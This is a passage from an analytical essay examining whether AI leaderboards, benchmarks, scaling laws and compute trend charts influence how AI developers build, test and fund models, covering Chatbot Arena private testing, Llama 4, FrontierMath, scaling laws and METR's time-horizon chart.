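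They don't measure this effect, though, and better models would attract more users even if nobody ranked them. A convincing study would track a model's sales after its rank changed for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as a correction to the scoring.

The evidence on how people use leaderboards is also thin. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of people they knew, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. The three who worked on language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best models, but the others felt no such pressure.

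Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that five barely knew leaderboards existed and only three described using one to narrow their options. Rankings can still influence people secondhand. A researcher who asks a colleague which model to use may get an answer the colleague took from a leaderboard.

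### The best of ten

Selective reporting works because every score contains some luck. Chatbot Arena converts its users' votes between pairs of answers into scores with roughly this meaning:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 15 points should win about 52%. A new model's score also depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. Early on, the margin of error is often about 20 points either way, equivalent to a standard error of about 10 points.

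Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model that are all equally good, with a true score of 1200. A typical set of results would be:

1185, 1190, 1193, 1196, 1199, 1201, 1204, 1207, 1210, 1215

The average is exactly right, but a developer that publishes only the top result reports 1215. In general,

expected best score = true score + k × standard error

where k grows with the number of variants. For a standard error of 10 points, the expected advantage is:

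| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained by publishing the best | 0 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 22 |

Only luck separates these variants, so the winner's score would fall back to about 1200 with fresh votes. Real variants also differ in quality. If the true scores of the ten varied around 1200 with a standard deviation of 20 points, the top score would average about 1234, and fresh votes would lower it only to about 1227. Arena voters would actually prefer that variant to the average one, but people who ask different questions or care less about style might not.

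As with preparation, this advantage distorts the slope of a trend line only while the size of the advantage is changing. If the leading developer tests one variant this year and 27 next year, its score will rise by about 20 points even if its models don't improve.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented the extent of this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using combined records of about two million Arena contests covering 243 models from 42 developers. Between January and March 2025, they also collected contests from the live site to identify models that developers were testing under false names. They found 27 such models from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

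The top spot on the leaderboard also changed quickly. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model took it on November 20, and another Google model regained it a day later. A day is too short to develop a new model, so Singh and colleagues infer that the companies were testing several variants at once. If so, the companies were at least considering the leaderboard when they chose what to release and when.

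To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Developers also got unequal amounts of data. Models from OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of the Arena's test questions, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Some models appeared in far more contests than others, and developers with more variants collected more questions. These questions are useful to developers because people repeat them, and about 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

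Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and compared them with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena:

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell slightly. The researchers take this as a sign that the gain was specific to the Arena, but MMLU is a poor check of that, since a model could get much better at answering people's questions without learning any more genetics or law. Training on the Arena's questions clearly prepares a model for the Arena, and some of the benefit may carry over to other chat users.

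Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and said their study grew out of Cohere's complaint that the Arena was showing its model to users too rarely.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy they had published in March 2024. They said they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. They also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by an AI model, so the experiment didn't show that Arena data would improve a model's score with human voters.

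LMArena's best argument was about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to estimate that testing ten variants could raise the best score by about 100 points, although elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena pointed out that these estimates depend on how different the variants are assumed to be. By its own analysis, the advantage was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in.

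A rough calculation supports this figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points by chance, or somewhat less if users declared many ties. Luck alone probably gave a modest advantage.

The operators were less convincing about the identical copies. They replied, correctly, that the scores of 1052 and 1069 were within the margin of error of each other, but a developer that picks the better of two results benefits from that error. In an earlier reply, they had said they published only the score of the model a developer released. As the independent developer Willison complained, this missed the paper's point, because a developer can wait for the results and release the model that scored best.

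The site, now called Arena, has changed its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that developers tested privately now has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. But developers can still test several variants and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit, perhaps three variants at a time, and to publish every result. Votes cast after release should remove most of the advantage from luck, but developers can still choose whichever variant Arena voters like best.

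Another reason the Arena is a poor source for long trend lines is that its mix of questions has changed. English questions fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, as more people wrote in Russian, Chinese and Korean. Models removed from the site in 2023 were never tested on the later mix, so a curve through each year's top score joins results from tests with different content.

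### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, its mid-size version. This put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers found in the fine print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version," which Meta had tuned for conversation and not released. "The model score that we got there is completely worthless to me," said Willison, who couldn't use the version that was tested.

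The downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when LMArena tested it, according to a summary of Wiggers's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*. This gap is not due to luck. Customers can learn little about one model from a different model's score, even if that score is perfectly accurate.

Meta replied that it experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also happened to do well on the Arena. Meta may well have built a conversational version for its own products anyway, but it chose to submit that version and to put its score in the announcement. Neither choice would have made sense without a public leaderboard.

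A rumor also spread that Meta had trained its models on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied it and blamed the models' uneven quality on software that still needed fixing. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit." In the same interview, summarized in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can pick the best model for each test without training any of them on the questions.

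LeCun was leaving to start a company with a rival approach to AI, and he said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. But he was a senior insider, and his account fits the version on the Arena. He also said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. If that is right, people's careers depended on how the company handled its scores, though the model's disappointing quality may have angered Zuckerberg just as much.

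The Verge also cites a report in *The Information* that Meta had repeatedly delayed Llama 4 because the model fell short of internal expectations, which were especially high after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Meta therefore adjusted the schedule to meet its own standard.

### Who could see FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and kept mostly unpublished. OpenAI later reported a record score of just over 25% on the test when it announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

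On the same day, Epoch AI updated the benchmark's paper to thank OpenAI for its support. A contractor who had worked on the problems then complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the contributing mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch AI had asked them to keep their problems off email and shared documents, and many assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

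According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was holding back for independent tests. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI could have told all the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it told only some.

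Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several people who replied to the post thought this agreement didn't address OpenAI's main advantage. OpenAI could test unfinished models on FrontierMath as often as it liked and keep the training methods that raised the score, without training on the problems. Its rivals would have to wait for Epoch AI to test their finished models. This would let OpenAI use the benchmark as a target in a way outsiders could hardly detect, although nobody has shown that it did.

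Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the 25% score OpenAI claimed for o3 was honest but said he couldn't vouch for it until his team had tested the model on the problems it was holding back. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%, according to Gülen (2025), *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

The difference does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports several innocent explanations. Epoch AI had used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public model was a different one and used less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the public version for speed and everyday use. A forecaster who used the December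 figure would have recorded a jump from under 2% to 25%, but the model that customers got four months later achieved less than half of that gain. It still scored at least five times as high as its predecessors.

Epoch AI promised that in future it would disclose sponsors and their access from the start. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It also records that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems because they contained errors, so scores from before and after that date do not belong on the same trend line.

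### Four scores for one coding test

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI announced new models in the same week of September 2026, and each reported its model's score on a programming benchmark called DeepSWE. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the claims. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. A reader could easily conclude that Meta had the best programming model.

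But the four companies had run different experiments. On a test like this, a model works inside a harness, a program that gives it instructions and tools, manages its memory and decides when to stop. The companies disclosed only part of their setups. In an earlier study that Marie cites, improving the harness raised a single model's score by 10.7 points, more than the 8 points between the first and last of the four new models.

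Google and Meta stated that they had taken competitors' DeepSWE results from a public leaderboard, and Google copied another figure from Anthropic's announcement. As Marie points out, there is nothing wrong with quoting a published result. But a company will usually tune the setup for its own new model, while the rival scores it quotes may be older and come from less favorable settings.

Some of the published figures for older models differ widely:

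| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta gave Anthropic's model a much higher AutomationBench score than Anthropic did, so Meta can't simply have been trying to make its competitors look weak. The two companies probably used different versions of the test, different tools or different limits. A forecaster could make the same model look almost twice as good by switching sources.

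A better harness helps customers who get it with the model. But in a trend line made from launch announcements, that improvement looks like progress in the models, and so does any gain from the company's extra work tuning the setup for the test.

Independent testers can avoid much of this by running every model in the same way, but they still have to decide what to test. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means raising a score step by step. He thinks developers are much better at raising scores than anyone is at building meaningful tests for the best models. If developers watch an independent index closely, its makers partly decide which abilities developers work on, even if they only wanted to compare models fairly.

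### Companies that already have users

A company with hundreds of millions of users might seem to have little reason to care about leaderboards. People who use a chatbot every day judge it by their own experience, and most will never look at a leaderboard. The interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues fit this view. Even among the eight computer scientists interviewed, several stayed with a model once it was good enough, and five chose partly on cost.

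Meta could already offer a chatbot to the users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, yet it tested more private variants than any other developer that Singh and colleagues tracked. This counts against the argument that companies with many users have less need for high leaderboard scores. Large companies also compete for business customers and researchers, who probably pay more attention to scores than the average user does. All four companies that announced models in September 2026 published tables of benchmark results.

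Developers may fund benchmarks and submit many variants to the Arena partly because both are cheap. One reader of the LessWrong post estimated from job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to create, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Submitting more variants to the Arena costs a developer little once it has trained them. A company might do both for a small gain in publicity, even if rank had almost no effect on its sales. Starting a large training run early to keep a place on a published curve would cost far more, so a company would need a much stronger reason to do it.

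## Compute scaling curves and the spending behind them

The largest AI developers spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing power, or "compute". A published curve that influenced those budgets would matter far more than one that influenced only a product announcement.

People often confuse scaling laws with compute trends. A scaling law relates a model's loss to the compute used to train it and contains no dates. A compute trend plots how much compute developers used each year. People's hopes and fears don't change the loss that a given amount of compute produces, just as they don't change the orbit of Merton's comet. They can change the compute trend, as they can the fate of his bank, because the trend depends on how people decide to spend their money.

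### Loss against compute

The best-known scaling law came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute. When they divided the compute in the best way between a larger model and more training, the loss followed a power law:

loss = (C₀ / compute)^0.05

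The constant C₀ depends on details such as how the developer splits text into tokens, the fragments that a model predicts. It cancels out of any comparison between two amounts of compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

To turn this into a forecast, one also has to assume how fast compute will grow. If it grows fourfold a year, the loss is multiplied by 4^(−0.05) each year, a fall of about 7%. If developers then stop adding compute, the loss stops falling, although the scaling law is as accurate as before. For a model that starts with a loss of 3.00, the formula gives:

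| Growth in compute per year | Fall in loss per year | Loss after four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.00 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.0% | 2.77 |
| 4-fold | 6.7% | 2.27 |
| 5-fold | 7.7% | 2.17 |
| 10-fold | 10.9% | 1.89 |

The 1.5-fold row shows roughly what would happen if a company stopped increasing its spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so the company would still make some progress from scaling, but less than a third as fast as with 4-fold growth.

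A trend in capability can also change even if the scaling law stays the same. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in 2024. Kaplan's formula covers only pretraining, so a capability forecast based on it would have missed any boost from the new reasoning models.

### A formula that developers followed

Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

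Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the two:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

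N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. Extra compute reduces only the part of the loss above E, which changes the arithmetic of the earlier example. If a model had a loss of 2.0 and E were 1.7, no amount of compute could lower its loss by more than 15%.

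The disagreement came partly from differences in method. During training, developers gradually reduce the size of each adjustment to the model, and the best schedule for this depends on how long the training will last. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

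Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by building Chinchilla, a model with about the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model a quarter of the size can train on four times as much text for the same cost. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher, and was cheaper to run. It looked quite different from the other large models of its time:

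| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues say that Kaplan's paper led the field to train larger and larger models. A later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also links GPT-3 to Kaplan's advice. GPT-3 is poor evidence that publication had an effect, because OpenAI already had the results. Models from other companies are better evidence. MT-NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but trained on slightly less text. No customer would have asked for that, and it wasted much of the compute. Several companies are more likely to make the same costly mistake if they have read the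 same work. The companies may have copied GPT-3's design instead of using Kaplan's formula, but OpenAI had published both.

Developers changed course again after the correction. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) credits Hoffmann and colleagues with moving the field from a focus on model size to balancing size against data. This supports the fourth premise, that publications change what developers do, better than most of the benchmark evidence does. But the formula affected how developers divided a budget, which doesn't show that it made the budget larger or the spending faster.

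### The curve that developers fell behind

A chart that OpenAI published in May 2018 is the obvious candidate for a trend line that affected the pace of AI development. *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold, when Moore's law would have produced sevenfold growth. In the body of the analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI rounded the growth rate to a factor of ten a year. It attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

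OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, and cited earlier exponential trends in computing as one reason. It expected costs to limit the trend eventually. At the time, the largest training runs used hardware worth several million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

Developers did not keep to this line. OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet, at the start of the chart, took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) Multiplying by 300,000 gives about 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero, the game-playing program at the end of the chart, which DeepMind announced in October 2017. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days.

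That is an increase of about 3,300-fold in a little under eight years. At the rate in OpenAI's chart, ten times a year, the increase would have been more than 50-million-fold. The comparison exaggerates the slowdown somewhat, because AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown five times a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four to six), which is half the rate in OpenAI's chart.

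The old rate soon became unaffordable. If compute had kept growing tenfold a year while chips improved by 49% a year, the cost of hardware for the largest training run would have risen 6.7-fold each year. Starting from $5 million in 2018, it would have passed $1 trillion in 2024.

The shortfall shows that publishing a steep curve was not enough to keep developers on it. It doesn't prove that nobody was trying to keep up, since a company can aim for a target and miss it, and growth might have been slower still without the chart. OpenAI also wrote the analysis largely for policymakers, urging them to prepare for more capable systems and to consider more funding for academic research, and did not propose a schedule for its competitors.

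### Why scaling appealed to companies

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist during these years, told Patel that companies loved scaling because it offered "a very low-risk way of investing your resources." He said a company that funds research may get nothing, whereas one that adds compute and data to a known recipe can expect a better model. He thought the word "scaling" itself had influenced people, because it described what to do. He said the age of scaling ran from roughly 2020 to 2025.

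His new company gives him a reason to say that this age is over, but less reason to misdescribe why it began. Still, he was describing a general mood and didn't mention any particular budget. He also doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything. Under Kaplan's formula, that increase would lower loss by about 21%, which is compatible with his view because the formula doesn't measure how useful a lower loss is.

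Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a similar belief among the group that left OpenAI to found the company. Contrary Research quotes him as saying they thought that "if you pour more compute into these models, they'll get better and better," with almost no end to it. This is a clear case of scaling results shaping a company's strategy, but it doesn't show that publishing them did. Amodei co-wrote Kaplan's paper and dates the belief to the group's own work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so, like Moore at Intel, he was acting on knowledge he had helped to produce.

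More recent company statements rely on the same relationship. In its October 2026 prospectus for a planned public share sale, Anthropic warned that developing and deploying its models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI has described a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models bring in users and revenue, and revenue pays for more compute (quoted in Parekh, *AI*). Both companies justify spending by its effect on their models, but neither statement mentions a published curve.

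There is still a reasonable case that the curves steered the pace of spending. A company can use a scaling law to estimate how much its models will improve with more compute, and a compute trend to estimate how much compute its rivals will have. Together, these let it estimate how much worse its models will be if it falls behind. Suppose two companies start level, and one increases its compute tenfold a year while the other manages only fivefold. After two years the slower company has a quarter as much compute, and by Kaplan's formula its loss is about 7% higher. A manager could take that calculation to the board and ask for more money before any customer had complained.

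Investors seem to pay attention to compute as well. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI used its lead in computing capacity as a selling point. If investors reward a company for having more compute, it has a reason to keep up with its rivals apart from what the compute does for its models.

### Would they have bought it anyway?

One objection is that larger models earned more money, so companies would have bought the compute without any published curve. This objection is strong for recent years. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in about twice that, $11.6 billion, in revenue. Parekh cites a *New York Times* report in which Amodei said that rapid growth had sharply increased the company's need for computing power. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest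 cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year, and that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand.

The timing of the boom also favors the explanation that buyers responded to a successful product. OpenAI's chart had been public since 2018 and Kaplan's scaling law since 2020. Yet Epoch AI dates the surge in chip sales to 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing about sixfold a year. If the curves alone had persuaded companies to buy, the surge would probably have come earlier.

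Revenue explains the earlier years less well. GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG all came before ChatGPT, when language models earned very little, so their developers must have been acting on expectations. Scaling laws gave them a reason to expect that larger models would be better, but there were other reasons to scale. In an interview for IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, the journalist Karen Hao traces OpenAI's commitment to scale to its leaders. By her account, Sutskever believed that a large enough neural network would develop humanlike intelligence, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, saw scaling as the fastest route to dominance. People with those convictions might have spent the money even if the measured curve had been less regular.

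A company that could afford to train large models could also measure a scaling law for itself, as DeepMind did with 400 training runs. Publishing scaling laws therefore probably mattered most to people who couldn't run the experiments, such as investors and smaller developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI also responded differently to the same scaling laws. Amodei had accused unnamed competitors of taking excessive risks, and Kim quotes him as saying in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less" than some other companies. Both companies could read the same papers, so the difference must have come from something else, such as their demand forecasts or tolerance for debt.

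Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year, or sevenfold from July 2025, and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Anthropic's revenue and spending are thus both growing faster than OpenAI's, as one would expect if revenue drives purchases. But the companies' rates of spending growth are much closer together than their rates of revenue growth. That could mean that both were trying to keep to a common pace, or only that Anthropic couldn't get as many chips as it wanted, and data from two companies isn't enough to tell which.

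Total spending is also a crude measure, because companies use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI attributes about $5 billion of OpenAI's 2024 spending to compute for research and training. A scaling law could most plausibly have influenced this portion, because a company hardly needs one to justify renting chips to serve customers who are already paying.

Expectations can play a larger part in long-term contracts. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments for compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, with some of the capacity due to start operating only between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Adding two items that Forlini lists separately, the company's deals with SpaceX and the leases on its planned data centers, gives about the same total. Anthropic's revenue in the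 third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, which is not enough on its own to justify commitments of this size.

Anthropic must therefore have relied on some forecast, but it could have been a forecast of customers' orders or of competitors' models. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. That competition would be a reason to buy compute well ahead of demand, whether or not anyone had published a trend.

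A year in which sales disappointed but the scaling law held would separate the explanations. A company guided by revenue would sign fewer new contracts, while one following a compute trend would keep signing them. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company, but that is still a rate of more than fourfold a year. One such quarter is too little to test this, especially as long contracts prevent a company from adjusting quickly. Another test would be if Epoch AI discovered an error and cut its estimate of compute growth from fivefold to threefold. A company steering by the estimate would then have a reason to slow down, while one with unfilled orders would not.

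### Chips, construction and money

Much of the present growth depends on decisions to spend. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models is rising 3.5-fold a year, and the two main sources of growth combine as

3.5 (cost) × 1.49 (performance per dollar) ≈ 5.2

which is close to its estimate of fivefold growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from better chips. The two estimates cover different periods, so the split is approximate.

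Individual companies have grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because the newer chips were also more efficient, its computing power grew to about 17 times what it had been.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in training runs is growing fivefold. If the largest run used 1% of the world's new compute in one year and both rates continued, its share would double every year and pass 100% within seven years. The top laboratories can increase their compute faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as production. If training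 compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, loss would fall by 4.5% a year instead of 7.7%, according to Kaplan's formula.

Developers have also gained compute by training for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the length of training runs is growing about 1.4-fold a year and could reach a full year by around 2029, with a plausible range of 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely. If runs stopped lengthening, a fivefold annual increase in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

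Epoch AI finds that a company also needs about two years to build a data center that draws a gigawatt, roughly the power used by a million American homes. A board that saw a trend line in December 2026 and decided to catch up could therefore expect such a site around December 2028. Until then, the company would have to rent compute from others. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it and could keep the compute for themselves.

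A persuasive curve could ease the limit on money more than any other limit, because lenders and shareholders also act on forecasts. Money does not seem to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reached that conclusion from Anthropic's expansion, and Mowshowitz finds that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. But if costs kept growing at the present rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $150 billion in four years and more than $500 billion in five, and lenders and shareholders would need enough confidence to fund it.

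## METR's time-horizon chart

Unlike compute curves, which measure the inputs to AI models, METR's time-horizon chart tries to measure what the models can do, in a unit that people without technical training can picture. Lee calls it the most famous chart in AI. If developers are following any published trend line of AI capability, it is most likely this one.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

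METR starts with its set of automatically scored tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to classify data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR uses these tasks to calculate a single number for each model.

METR first recruited software engineers and timed them, typically collecting about four attempts at each task. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one engineer an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

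Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times without help. Only success counts, and the time the model takes plays no part. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a human time t. More capable models have a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. The left side is then zero, so

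time horizon = 2^(α / β)

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.69, which means that the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |

At 80% success, this model's horizon is only 15 minutes. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for an hour or do everything a person can do in an hour. *MIT Technology Review*, in the article that Newsroom America summarizes, said people had often misread the chart because its measures are complex.

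METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. METR doesn't use the release dates to calculate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

### Results since March 2025

The first version of the chart showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold each year at the first rate and 10-fold at the second.

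| Date | Best model | Time horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | Original set of 170 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original set of 170 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Revised set of 228 |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

METR changed the benchmark because it kept running short of tasks hard enough for new models. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark was nearly saturated again. Cotra gave the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, with the top about 12 times the bottom.

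With so few hard tasks left, details of the analysis began to matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modeling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

Figures from different task sets are hard to compare. The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November implies a doubling time of about eight months, slower than the original trend. But if the 12-hour estimate was right and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it should have reached about 75 hours by November. Either the February estimate was too high or the new tasks are harder for models than older tasks of the same length, or both.

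Cotra's forecasts show how confusing this can be. In mid-January she guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought that was much too low, but the November figure was close to it. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a report that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is closer to 40 hours than 27. At the latest doubling time, that difference is only about two months of progress.

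### Forecasters, investors and developers

Forecasters adopted the chart early. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI rapidly overtaking human researchers. The group called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," according to Transformer. Nguyen and Fithian cite *New York Times* articles that describe METR as an informal umpire for AI and compare the chart to Moore's law. *The Atlantic* used the chart as evidence that AI was not a financial bubble.

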